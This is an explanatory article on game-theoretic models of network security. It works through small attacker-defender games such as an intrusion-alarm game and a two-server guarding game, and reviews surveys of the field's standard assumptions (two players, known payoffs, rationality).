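# Two-player attacker-defender games in network security and their standard assumptions

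## How a security problem becomes a two-player game

Network security means protecting computers and the connections between them from people who want to break in, steal data or stop a service from working. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied part of this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. The survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) reports that most security games have one attacker and one defender. The attacker chooses whether, where or how to attack. The defender, whoever decides how to protect the network, chooses what to watch, what to block and when to respond. Researchers use these games to guide the defender's decisions and to predict what attackers will do.

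### Why an attack is not a fixed risk

A company could treat break-ins the way it treats floods, by estimating the chance of one, multiplying it by the damage, and comparing the result with the price of protection. Suppose a breach costs the company 5, and raising an alarm and investigating it costs 1. Alarms are then worth their price whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/5. If the company estimates from past records that the chance is 1/10, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.5, so it saves money by raising no alarms.

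Unlike the chance of a flood, the chance of an attack depends on what the company decides. If the attacker learns that the company never raises the alarm, he attacks every time, and the company loses 5 each time. The company then increases its estimate of the chance of an attack and raises the alarm every time, so the attacks stop. Its estimate falls, and it switches the alarms off again. Whenever the company acts on an estimate other than 1/5, the attacker's response makes that estimate wrong.

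Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected to how many firms tuned their intrusion detection systems (IDSs), the software that watches a network or machine and raises alarms at suspicious activity. A more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The firms looked for the best balance but assumed that hackers would behave the same under any setting. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan compared this fixed-risk method with a game-theoretic one. The game-theoretic method cost firms less under most circumstances, because the fixed-risk method often made the system too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two methods led to similar settings, however, the fixed-risk method cost the same or less. It also needs only an estimate of the attack probability, which a firm can get more easily than attackers' gains and losses.

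### Strategies and equilibrium

Manshaei and colleagues define a game by its players and each player's available strategies and payoff function. A payoff is the number a player assigns to an outcome, equal to its benefits minus its costs. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) includes equipment, slower service, and false alarms over harmless events in the costs of defence.

A pure strategy is one fixed action, such as always raising the alarm. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as raising the alarm with probability 5/6. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe mixing as a way for defenders to spread limited defences without leaving a gap that the attacker can count on.

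A player's best response is a strategy that gives the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. When both players use best responses to each other, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Let U(d, a) be the defender's expected payoff and V(d, a) the attacker's when the defender uses strategy d and the attacker uses a. The pair (d, a) is an equilibrium if U(d, a) ≥ U(d′, a) for every alternative d′ and V(d, a) ≥ V(d, a′) for every alternative a′.

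Although there are infinitely many mixed strategies, checking whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium only requires testing whether either player would gain by switching to a pure strategy. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that the payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. In the paper's game, a defender chooses sensors and an attacker chooses routes through a network, and on some networks no pair of pure strategies is stable. An equilibrium still exists because a finite network has finitely many routes that never visit the same point twice, and the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix.

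### The alarm game

Adding payoffs for the attacker turns the company's dilemma into one of the smallest games in the intrusion-detection literature. The defender either raises an alarm or does not, and the attacker either attacks or waits. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 1 for every alarm, whether or not there is an attack, but an alarm stops any attack. An attacker stopped by an alarm loses 1. If there is an attack and no alarm, the defender loses 5 and the attacker gains 5.

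Both players know this table, so the game has complete information, meaning that every player knows who is playing, the available actions and everyone's payoffs. Huang and Zhu (2018) make the same assumption in the baseline security game of *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*. Perfect information means that every player sees all the moves already made. The alarm game lacks it, because each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Chess has both complete and perfect information. A defender who can read every command an intruder types, but does not know what the intruder wants, has perfect information without complete information. Writing in the field does not always keep the two terms apart. Shamma's (2010) lecture on cyber security, *Science of Security and Game Theory*, lists a game almost identical to the alarm game under "perfect info", though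 its players choose without seeing each other's moves.

Players can choose blind at different times, as Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu explain, as long as each commits before learning what the other has done. In an intrusion-detection case study for PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, the defender deploys one detection library per round, and each library can detect only certain attacks. If the players took turns, whoever moved second would see the other's choice and win easily. An attacker who knew which library was running, for example, would pick an attack it could not detect.

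No pair of pure strategies in the alarm game is stable. If the defender raises the alarm and the attacker attacks, the attacker does better by waiting, which yields 0 instead of −1. Once the attacker waits, the defender does better without the alarm, also getting 0 instead of −1. With no alarm, the attacker gets 5 by attacking instead of 0 by waiting. The defender would then rather lose 1 with the alarm than 5 without it, so the cycle starts over. This cycle depends on the attacker gaining from an attack on an unprotected target but not on a protected one. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* explicitly imposes that condition on its payoffs to keep the game from being trivial.

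So the players have to mix. Let q be the probability of an alarm and p the probability of an attack.

- Attacking gives the attacker −1 × q + 5 × (1 − q), which is 5 − 6q, and waiting gives 0. The two are equal when q = 5/6.
- Raising the alarm gives the defender −1 whatever happens, and not raising it gives −5p. The two are equal when p = 1/5.

The payoffs have to be equal because a player who did better with one action would always use it, and the circle would start again. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) solves a larger game using the same condition, that all the actions a player mixes over must have the same expected payoff.

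In equilibrium, the defender raises the alarm with probability 5/6 and the attacker attacks with probability 1/5. The defender's expected payoff is −1 and the attacker's is 0. Over thirty rounds, there are on average twenty-five alarms, twenty of them false, and six attacks, one of which gets through. The defender pays 25 for the alarms and 5 for the breach. *Game Theory Meets Network Security* (Zhu and Rass, 2018) describes security in these economic terms, as the point where attacking has become more expensive than not attacking. In this game, that point is an alarm rate of 5/6, above which an attack loses money on average.

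### What happens when the payoffs change

Suppose a breach costs the defender 10 instead of 5, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. The alarm rate does not change, because it comes from the equation 5 − 6q = 0, which contains only the attacker's payoffs. The attack rate comes from the defender's payoffs, and the new condition, −10p = −1, halves it to 1/10.

If the defender responded to the greater danger by raising the alarm more than five times in six, attacking would no longer be worthwhile, so the attacker would stop and the alarms would be a waste of money. If the attacker kept attacking one time in five, the defender would now strictly prefer to raise the alarm every time, which would also make attacking not worthwhile. The game returns to equilibrium only when attacks are rare enough that the defender is again indifferent between raising the alarm and not raising it.

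The same calculation works for other changes, made one at a time to the original game.

| Change | Alarm rate | Attack rate | Chance of a breach per round | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/6 | 1/5 | 1/30 | −1 |
| Breach costs the defender 10, not 5 | 5/6 | 1/10 | 1/60 | −1 |
| Breach brings the attacker 10, not 5 | 10/11 | 1/5 | 1/55 | −1 |
| Caught attacker loses 5, not 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | −1 |
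| Every alarm costs 0.5, not 1 | 5/6 | 1/10 | 1/60 | −0.5 |
| False alarm costs 2, not 1 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | −5/3 |

Surprisingly, the harsher penalty does not reduce attacks. Instead, the defender raises fewer alarms, so breaches become three times as common. Of these changes, only cheaper alarms leave the defender better off. More expensive false alarms leave the defender worse off and lead to more attacks. Complexity Explorer's online course lesson *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium in Cyber Security* uses this result as a quiz question.

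Shamma's version of the game uses letters in place of numbers, with w for the value of the asset, m for the cost of monitoring it, c for the cost of carrying out an attack and f for the extra loss when an attack fails. His two equations give an attack probability of m/w and a monitoring probability of (w − c)/(w + f). With w = 5, m = 1, c = 0 and f = 1, these are 1/5 and 5/6, the same as in the alarm game. (The defender's payoffs in the two games differ by a constant 5, which doesn't affect any comparison between actions.) But in Shamma's game the asset is worth the same to both sides, so doubling w changes both probabilities, to 1/10 and 10/11. The monitoring probability stays the same only if a breach becomes worse for the defender without becoming more tempting for the attacker. A new fine for leaking customer records would meet that condition, but a doubling in the size of the customer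 database probably wouldn't.

The result also requires a reliable detector. Manshaei and colleagues reproduce a payoff table in which the IDS catches only a fraction α of attacks, and an attack on a monitored target brings the attacker (1 − α)w − c. If the asset is worth w = 10 and an attack costs c = 1, the attacker still profits under constant monitoring unless the IDS catches more than nine attacks in ten. With a weaker detector, the players' responses no longer form a circle, because the attacker attacks every time, whatever the alarm rate.

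*A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* calls the equilibrium "a stable and optimal solution for both players". It is stable, but "optimal" is too strong, at least for the alarm game. If the defender never raised the alarm and the attacker never attacked, each would get 0, which is better for the defender than the equilibrium and no worse for the attacker. That outcome is not stable, because the attacker could get 5 by attacking.

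Nor is it obvious that a defender should follow the 5/6 rule. Both players are indifferent at equilibrium, as Shamma points out, so neither loses anything by drifting away from the exact odds as long as the other keeps to them. A permanent alarm also gives the defender −1, and gives it for certain. The 5/6 mixture gives −5/3 against an attacker who, for whatever reason, attacks every time. A defender who doubts the attacker's payoffs, or the attacker's arithmetic, has a fair case for the permanent alarm. (In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, this conflict disappears, because the equilibrium strategy is also the safest one.)

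The probabilities in these models also need a practical meaning for someone running a network. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, criticise the literature for not always explaining or justifying its use of randomised actions. In the alarm game, the 5/6 can reasonably be read as the share of suspicious events that staff investigate, picked at random, and the 1/5 as the share of opportunities that intruders take. Other models need their own interpretation.

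The alarm game gets its answer from a handful of decisions about what to put in the table and what to leave out. Collins and colleagues, who sorted 80 papers by their assumptions, divide such decisions into those about the structure of the model and those about what the players know. Anyone building a security game has to settle these:

- the player set: one attacker and one defender, or more on either side;
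- the actions: a yes-or-no choice, a list of targets, or an amount such as a budget;
- the payoffs: what each side gains and loses, and whether one side's loss is the other's gain;
- the timing: a single round, many rounds or continuous play, and whether the network changes along the way;
- the order of moves: both sides at once, or one after the other has committed to a strategy;
- what each side can observe: the other's past moves, and which machines the attacker already controls;
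- what each side knows about the other: its aims, its skills and the actions open to it.

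## The main surveys and what they show about the standard assumptions

Most researchers take their assumptions from earlier papers, and surveys since about 2010 have recorded what those assumptions are. The surveys divide up the field differently and draw on different sets of papers. Only some give counts, so "most models" can mean quite different things in different surveys.

### Sorting by the form of the game

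*A survey of game theory as applied to network security* (Roy, Ellis and colleagues, 2010) classifies games by their mathematical form. A game is static if each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, and dynamic if moves happen in sequence. It also has either complete or incomplete information, and either perfect or imperfect information. A static game cannot have perfect information, so there are six classes, two static and four dynamic. The alarm game is static, with complete but imperfect information.

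This scheme is more useful for solving a game than for choosing which game to use for a particular network, because the class largely determines which kind of equilibrium to look for.

Roy and colleagues listed four weaknesses in the models they surveyed. Two concern stochastic games, in which the network moves between states with probabilities set by the current state and both players' actions. These games assumed that the defender always detects an attack and that the transition probabilities are fixed and known before play begins. Models of all kinds had the two sides acting in step, which real attackers and defenders often do not do. Most models also became unmanageable as the network grew.

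The same survey repeats seven difficulties that Hamilton and colleagues listed in 2002, when they considered applying game theory to information warfare. Security researchers have few records of games between real players, whereas chess has a vast record of them. An attacker and a defender can each make several moves at once, unlike chess players, who make one at a time. Either side can wait as long as it likes before acting, and it is hard to say exactly when a move takes effect. The number and kind of legal moves can change during play, for example when somebody discovers a new software flaw. The defender may misjudge the attacker's ultimate goal and may not notice when the attacker's resources or aims change.

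Three of the seven difficulties concern time, and the field has made little progress on them. When Collins and colleagues tallied what players in security games have to know, they left out the timescale because the literature does not discuss whether continuous or discrete time is more plausible.

*Game Theoretical Modelling of Network/Cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) also organises its review by the form of the game, and includes repeated games and cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements. Its most important objection applies to every class. A Nash equilibrium presumes that the structure of the game and all the possible moves are common knowledge, which means that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Yet some of the largest problems in security come from actions that nobody anticipated. If the attacker in the alarm game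 has a third option that the defender left out of the table, such as an attack that triggers no suspicion, the alarm rate of 5/6 offers no protection against it.

### Sorting by the security problem

Manshaei and colleagues instead grouped the work by security problem. Their six groups are jamming and eavesdropping on communication links, networks that organise themselves without a central operator (such as networks of vehicles), intrusion detection, anonymity and privacy, the economics of security, and cryptography.

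They state that most security games have one attacker and one defender, but they give no count. They say researchers usually analyse these games as zero-sum, and they describe a separate class in which several players cooperate or compete. That class makes up a good part of the 21 entries in their overview. One entry concerns intrusion detection systems that need an incentive to help each other. Another concerns users deciding whether to install security patches, where each user's choice affects the others. The claim that most games have two players is therefore easier to accept for jamming and intrusion detection than for privacy or cryptography.

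A two-player game can also represent more than two parties. In the jamming games that Manshaei and colleagues describe, the sender and receiver of a message usually form a single player, since both want the message to get through. In a game about vehicle networks, one player represents a group of identical attackers. The number of players is thus the number of decision-makers the modeller chose to treat separately, which can be much smaller than the number of people or machines in the conflict.

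The sample that Collins and colleagues studied falls under four uses of game theory:

- Intrusion detection accounts for 15 papers, on when a detection system should raise an alarm or where in the network to place it.
- Another 26 papers deal with advanced persistent threats (APTs). These are attackers with ample resources and a specific target, who gain a foothold on one computer and then work their way through the network in stages.
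- Moving target defence, with 28 papers, means that the defender keeps changing the system's configuration so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. This group includes work on honeypots, which are fake machines that lure attackers into revealing themselves.
- The remaining 12 papers are about firms that decide whether to share information about threats with each other.

(These numbers add up to 81, so one of the 80 papers presumably counts twice.)

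The type of game tends to depend on the security problem it models. In FlipIt, a game designed for stealthy attacks, either side can seize control of a computer at any time, but neither knows who currently holds it. Ten of the eleven FlipIt models in the sample are about APTs, while nine of the twelve stochastic games are about moving target defence. How often an assumption appears in a survey therefore depends on which problems its papers address. A survey with fewer papers on APTs would include fewer games in which the players are uncertain who is in control.

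### Counting players and solutions

Collins and colleagues compared seven earlier surveys and judged that four covered assumptions to some extent and none did so thoroughly. Their own survey comes closest to a systematic count.

They searched Google Scholar for six phrases, including "stealthy game" and "intrusion detection system game", and examined the top 20 results of two searches for each phrase. One search covered papers from 2017 to 2022. The other looked for influential papers of any date, and they kept at most the five most cited. A paper had to address a cybersecurity problem, formulate a game and offer a solution with some meaning for security. It also had to come from an English-language venue with a minimum level of citations. The searches produced 147 papers, and 80 remained after they removed duplicates and papers outside their scope, such as those on privacy.

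Of the models in these papers, 76% have only two players, and 79% use Nash equilibrium or a variant of it as the solution. One variant is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other observes it and chooses the best response. Another is the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which applies when players know only the probabilities of each other's private characteristics.

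The 76% includes every two-player game in the sample, so it only approximates the share of games with one attacker and one defender. The sample includes the twelve papers on sharing threat information, in which the firms are all defenders deciding whether to help each other. A game between two such firms raises the two-player share and a game between many firms lowers it, although neither shows how researchers model attacks.

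Excluding the twelve papers on sharing gives a rough correction to the headline figure. About 61 of the 80 papers have two players. By the survey's description, at least six of the sharing papers involve more than two firms, so at most six of the 61 are about sharing. That leaves at least 55 two-player papers among the other 68, or about 81%. The two-player assumption is therefore somewhat more common in models of attack and defence than in the full set of papers.

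In the survey's tally, two-player games are more common in papers on APTs (22 of 26) than in those on intrusion detection (10 of 15). Some of the other intrusion detection papers treat several detection systems in a cloud as separate players, which may or may not cooperate.

These figures describe how researchers build models. They do not measure how often a network faces one attacker at a time, or how much worse a plan made for one attacker performs against three. Collins and colleagues did not test the models against measurements from real networks, because they consider measuring the models' parameters an open problem. Their selection also favours well-cited papers, whose choices later authors have probably copied, and stops at 2022.

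### What the models leave unstated

No model that Collins and colleagues examined fully specifies what the players are assumed to know. Their standard is demanding, and a paper that lists its players, actions, payoffs, timing and information would still not meet it. The full list has twelve elements, from the current state of the network to the order of play. Three are sets of possibilities: the groups of players that might be present, the actions they might have and the payoffs they might hold. Collins and colleagues introduced these sets into the field, so earlier authors could hardly have reported on them.

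In classical game theory, an equilibrium is mainly a prediction of where players will end up, and they can get there by trial and error without calculating it. But a network defender is supposed to calculate the equilibrium beforehand and then act on it, which requires knowing every payoff in the table. In the alarm game, the defender's alarm rate of 5/6 depends entirely on the attacker's payoffs. A firm could measure the cost of its own false alarms and breaches, as Collins and colleagues point out, but would find it much harder to measure what an attack costs the attacker or what the attacker expects to gain.

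They also recommend, more modestly, that the whole game be stated explicitly. Papers usually define the players, actions and payoffs in mathematical notation and leave the rest in the surrounding text, where it takes some expertise to work out what a defender would have to know.

### Reviews that go beyond computer networks

Attacker-defender games have a longer history in the protection of airports, ports and power lines, and reviews of that work find similar assumptions. *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024), by Kyle Hunt and Jun Zhuang, covers 127 journal articles. According to the University at Buffalo (2023), where both work, the articles date from 2005 to 2021 and cover topics such as infrastructure protection, screening and patrolling. In a typical problem, a government must divide limited resources among several airports while an adversary looks for the weak one. The review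 is therefore evidence about the wider family of games to which network security games belong.

Hunt and Zhuang found that most of the articles assume complete information, perfect rationality and risk neutrality. Perfect rationality means that each player always chooses what best serves its aims. Risk neutrality means that a player cares only about the average result.

In the alarm game, the equilibrium attack rate depends on the assumption that the defender is risk-neutral. When the attacker attacks one time in five, a risk-neutral defender is indifferent between a certain loss of 1 from the alarm and a one-in-five chance of losing 5 without it. If those numbers are sums of money, many firms would rather pay the 1 than take the gamble. Such a firm would be indifferent only if attacks were rarer, so the equilibrium attack rate would fall below 1/5. The alarm rate would remain 5/6.

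However, Hunt and Zhuang report that a modeller who drops complete information needs new assumptions about how to represent the uncertainty, and that models that include attitudes to risk can become too hard to solve. Most of the articles they reviewed reach closed-form solutions, which are explicit formulas like Shamma's m/w for the attack probability. These formulas make it easy to see the effect of changing a payoff, which is probably one reason modellers keep the standard assumptions. According to the University at Buffalo, Hunt and Zhuang want future studies to consult subject experts and test the models in real-world scenarios.

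A more recent review deals more directly with networks, though these include railways and power grids. Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025), in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, write that traditional models of defending many targets often assume a single defender and a single attacker, but they give no percentage. As an exception, they cite a 2016 study of rail security by Insua and colleagues, in which several attackers act without coordinating.

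The surveys seem to conflict on the order of moves. Hausken and colleagues say that the defender moves first in most models, but Collins and colleagues count only 5 of their 41 papers on intrusion detection and APTs in which the players move in sequence. The difference in subject matter probably explains most of this. A government builds its barriers before anyone attacks them, and an attacker can often see them. Intrusion detection and stealthy attacks go on continually, and neither side knows what the other is doing at that moment. Hausken and colleagues name cybersecurity as one of the fast-moving fields where games with simultaneous moves occur. Moving target defence is an exception within cybersecurity. Collins and colleagues note that its models often let the attacker observe how frequently the defender uses each configuration before choosing an attack.

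In *Game Theory in Cybersecurity*, Egan, Gautam and Ben-Idris (2025) give a five-page introduction meant to help game theorists and security specialists understand each other's methods. They cover cooperative as well as non-cooperative approaches, including information sharing, so they treat the field as more than a contest between an attacker and a defender. They do not provide a new count of assumptions.

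### The same assumptions in recent models

Models published after the period the counts cover still make the standard assumptions, and some state them explicitly. *Modelling and Research on Intuitionistic Fuzzy Goal-Based Attack and Defence Game* (2023) models an attacker who tries to break up a network by destroying some of its nodes and a defender who protects some of them. It explicitly assumes that there is one attacker and one defender, that both know the complete layout of the network and each other's strategies and benefits, and that both are "absolutely rational".

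*An Attacker–Defender Game Model with Constrained Strategies*, from 2024, describes a similar contest between two rational players with complete information. If the attacker hits an unprotected node, the network loses all of that node's links. The two sides choose simultaneously and only once, so neither can adapt to the other's choice. The stated purpose of the simultaneous choice is to capture strategic secrecy, but only the choices are secret, since each side already knows the network, the other side's options and the result of every combination.

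*Analysis of Complex Network Attack and Defense Game Strategies*, published in October 2025, criticises some earlier network studies for relying on complete information. It argues that in practice defenders can conceal parts of the network or mislead attackers with disguises and false information.

The assumption of two players attracts less argument. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, 2024) is mainly about what defenders believe attackers know. It aims to make the modelling assumptions "as explicit and general as possible", yet it assumes a single attacker and a single defender "without loss of generality", a phrase mathematicians use when a simplification leaves the result unchanged. Collins and colleagues would dispute its use here, because real attackers can affect each other, directly or indirectly, and so complicate the defender's situation. Whether the simplification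 is harmless depends on the game.

### Six standard assumptions

The table below lists the assumptions that recur across the surveys. The last column, based on the tally by Collins and colleagues, shows how many of the 41 papers on intrusion detection and APTs make each assumption.

Only 15 of the 41 papers assume an observed state, although Collins and colleagues list it among the common assumptions. Single-round games such as the alarm game have no changing state to observe, and FlipIt is designed to hide who is in control. Stochastic games do assume an observed state, but most of them deal with moving target defence, which the 41 papers don't cover. Nine of the 15 papers use Bayesian games, whose players must see past moves to update their beliefs about each other. The tally has no entry for rationality, so the evidence in that row comes from elsewhere.

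| Assumption | What the model takes for granted | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | One attacker and one defender make all the decisions. | 32 of 41 |
| Known actions | Each side knows every action open to the other. | 41 of 41 |
| Known payoffs | The defender knows what the attacker gains or loses from each outcome. | 31 of 41, and one more in part |
| Observed state | Both sides can see the current state of the network, such as which machines the attacker controls, or the history of play. | 15 of 41 |
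| Synchronised moves | Both sides choose together, at the same fixed steps. | 20 of 41, one of them only in part |
| Full rationality | Each side works out its best response and never makes a mistake. | The majority of the 127 articles that Hunt and Zhuang reviewed |

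## Payoffs: what each side stands to gain and lose

In the alarm game, the defender loses as much from a successful attack as the attacker gains, but a false alarm loses the defender 1 and gains the attacker nothing. Many modellers rule out such mismatches by assuming a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A single table of payoffs then describes both sides, and the defender has a limit on expected losses that holds whatever the attacker does.

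### Guarding one of two servers

Suppose a company has a database server worth 10 and a mail server worth 4. Its only security analyst can watch one server at a time and stops any attack on that server. The attacker picks one server without knowing which one the analyst is watching. The table gives the defender's loss, which is also the attacker's gain.

| | Guard database | Guard mail |
|---|---|---|
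| **Attack database** | 0 | 10 |
| **Attack mail** | 4 | 0 |

If the analyst always watches the database, the attacker takes the mail server and the company loses 4. If the analyst always watches the mail server, the attacker takes the database and the company loses 10. The analyst can reduce the expected loss below 4 by choosing at random which one to watch. If the analyst watches the database with probability g, the expected loss is 10(1 − g) from an attack on the database and 4g from an attack on the mail server. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at g = 5/7, which gives an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.9.

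The attacker's probabilities come from the same kind of equation. If he attacks the database with probability h, the company loses 4(1 − h) on average by guarding the database and 10h by guarding the mail server. These are equal at h = 2/7. The attacker therefore attacks the database, the more valuable server, less than a third of the time, because the analyst usually guards it. A company that inferred what he values from how often he attacked each server would rank the servers in the wrong order.

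### What the defender can guarantee

If the company guards the database with probability g = 5/7, an attack on the database succeeds two times in seven and the company loses 10 when it does. An attack on the mail server succeeds five times in seven, with a loss of 4. The expected loss is 20/7 in both cases, so it stays the same whether the attacker chooses a server carefully or by tossing a coin.

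The attacker can also guarantee himself an average gain of 20/7, whichever server the analyst watches, by hitting the database with probability 2/7. With fixed actions, the company could guarantee only that it loses no more than 4, and the attacker could not guarantee any gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies always close this gap between the guarantees in a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a result called the minimax theorem. The value of the game is the amount at which the two guarantees are equal.

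A computer can find the value with a linear program, which minimises or maximises a quantity under constraints that contain no products or powers of the unknowns. In the form that von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives for any zero-sum game, the program for the two servers is:

- minimise v
- subject to 10(1 − g₁) ≤ v and 4(1 − g₂) ≤ v
- with g₁ + g₂ = 1, and neither g₁ nor g₂ below 0.

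g₁ and g₂ are the probabilities of guarding the database and the mail server, and v is the worst expected loss. Each additional attack adds one line to the linear program. The attacker's problem is a second linear program, called the "dual" of the first, and the two have the same optimal value whenever both have solutions. This equality gives a short proof of the minimax theorem.

The guarantee applies only to averages, so the company can still lose 10 on a given day. As von Stengel points out, the guarantee still holds if the attacker knows the odds, but not if the attacker knows where the analyst is at the moment of the attack.

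The payoffs matter most. If the defender actually loses 20 when the database is breached, attacks on it cause an average loss of 40/7, twice the supposed limit. For the guarantee to hold, the numbers in the table must be at least as large as the defender's true losses. They need not match the attacker's gains, because the guarantee does not depend on why he attacks.

### Why the third server gets no protection

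Suppose the company adds a print server worth 2. The analyst should ignore it, because even an attack that always succeeds there brings the attacker only 2, less than the 20/7 expected from attacking either of the others. If the analyst moved a tenth of the working day from the database to the print server, the expected loss from an attack on the database would rise from 20/7 to 27/7. The move would reduce only the loss from an attack on the print server, which a sensible attacker would not make anyway.

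This advice depends on how much protection the defender has. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* models a contest over many targets at once, and one version of its game works like the guarded servers. Its formulas give the budget at which each target becomes worth defending. With less than 0.6 of an analyst's time, the company should watch only the database. Between 0.6 and 1.3, it should divide the time between the database and the mail server, and above 1.3 it should also cover the print server. Two analysts would guard the database, mail server and print server with probabilities 15/17, 12/17 and 7/17, for an expected loss of 20/17.

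With many servers, the calculation stays manageable only if the total payoff is the sum of the servers' individual payoffs. There are about 17 trillion ways to guard 10 servers out of 100, but with additive payoffs the defender can work with 100 numbers, the probabilities of guarding each server. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) use this shortcut for games in which the attacker hits several targets at once. They find seven possible kinds of equilibrium, or five if a guard always stops the attack. The first targets to drop out are those worth least to the attacker when unguarded.

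The assumption that losses add up works poorly for two servers that hold copies of the same files. The defender might lose 1 if either server is compromised and 10 if both are. *Non-additive Security Games* (Wang, Liu and Shroff, 2016) therefore gives each set of targets its own value. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) applies the idea to an attacker who can hit several targets. Its game is zero-sum only if the two sides' payoffs cancel for every set. Non-additive games are more realistic but much harder to solve. Clanin and Bhattacharya note that finding an equilibrium in them is NP-hard in general, so no known method is sure to solve large cases efficiently.

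### When the attacker wants something else

A zero-sum game requires the attacker to value each target exactly as the defender does. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, called this unrealistic, because a target's value to an attacker also depends on its propaganda value and the difficulty of the attack. Bier was writing mainly about terrorism, but the difficulty of an attack is enough to make the assumption fail in a computer network too, because the time an intruder spends breaking in is a loss to the intruder without being a gain to the defender.

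If the attacker values both servers at 10 while the company's losses remain 10 and 4, the game becomes general-sum. In equilibrium the analyst watches each server half the time, because with any other split the attacker would always choose the less guarded one. The attacker still hits the database with probability 2/7, and the company's expected loss is still 20/7. But the analyst's strategy no longer guarantees that limit, since the company loses 5 on average if the attacker always hits the database.

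The company could instead ignore the attacker's payoffs and keep to the zero-sum rate of 5/7, which limits its expected loss to 20/7 whatever the attacker wants. But if it has good information about the attacker, it may lose more this way than it needs to. If an analyst knew that a spy cared only about e-mail, the analyst would watch the mail server all the time and the company would lose nothing. At the zero-sum rate, the spy gets through five times in seven, and the company's expected loss is 20/7.

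In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied a class of general-sum games that includes this one. The attacker hits one target, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They proved that the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. The same kind of linear program can therefore find them, with the attacker's gains in place of the defender's losses. This makes the games easy to solve, but the solution depends on the attacker's gains, which the defender knows least about.

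General-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. If each side plays its strategy from a different equilibrium, the result may not be an equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in their class of games the result is always an equilibrium, although the defender's payoff can still vary. In one of their examples, the defender always guards the same one of two targets, and the attacker is indifferent between them. The defender gets 1 in the equilibrium where the attacker always attacks the guarded target and 2/3 in the one where he attacks it only two times in three, but the defender cannot choose which equilibrium is played.

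In *Game Strategies in Network Security*, Lye and Wing (2002) counted multiple equilibria as an advantage because the defender learns more from each one about how an attacker might behave. That is reasonable for studying attackers, but a defender who has to choose one plan would probably prefer the zero-sum case, where every equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

### Budgets that can be divided

Money and staff time can be split among targets in any amounts, unlike an analyst, who either watches a server or does not. The simplest way to model a divisible budget is to give each target to whichever side spends more on it. The basic game in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) is harsher on the defender, who must outspend the attacker on every node to keep the system safe. The attacker's relative strength is nY/X, where n is the number of nodes and Y and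 X are the attacker's and defender's budgets. With ten nodes, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's budget has a relative strength of 1.

In practice, the side that spends slightly more does not always win. A contest success function gives the probability that an attack succeeds, based on what both sides spend. A common form is xᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ), where x is the attacker's spending, y is the defender's, and a measures how much spending matters. An attacker who spends twice as much as the defender succeeds with probability 2/3 if a = 1 and about 0.59 if a = 1/2.

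*Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* compares this ratio form with a product form. In the product form, f(x) is the effectiveness of an attack and g(y) that of the defence. Both lie between 0 and 1 and rise with spending, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The probability of a breach is f(x)(1 − g(y)). In equilibrium, every target i, worth wᵢ, has to satisfy two conditions:

- Defender: wᵢ f(xᵢ) g′(yᵢ) = ĉ + ρ if the defender spends anything on the target, and wᵢ f(xᵢ) g′(yᵢ) ≤ ĉ + ρ if not.
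- Attacker: wᵢ f′(xᵢ)(1 − g(yᵢ)) = c + λ if the attacker spends anything on it, and wᵢ f′(xᵢ)(1 − g(yᵢ)) ≤ c + λ if not.

The left side of each condition is the benefit of spending slightly more on the target. On the right, ĉ and c are the prices of a unit of defence and attack, while ρ and λ are the values of an extra unit of budget to each side. ρ or λ is zero if that side has budget left over. So the last unit of spending earns the same return on every target a player uses, and the player skips any target where even the first unit would earn less.

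The defender may protect only the most valuable targets under the product form, but both sides spend something on every target under the ratio form. If f and g have the power form above and both sides use their full budgets, each divides its budget in proportion to the targets' values. For servers worth 10, 4 and 2, the shares are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

The print server, which deserved no protection from the analyst, now gets an eighth of the budget, though its value hasn't changed. In the ratio form, even the smallest attack on an undefended target is certain to succeed, so the first bit of defence is extremely effective. Anyone who uses this form has effectively decided in advance that every target should get some defence. Before following such a plan, a defender would want to know whether a small initial effort protects a real server that well. Installing an available security update might,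 but an hour of an analyst's attention each month probably wouldn't.

### Bier's case for leaving targets undefended

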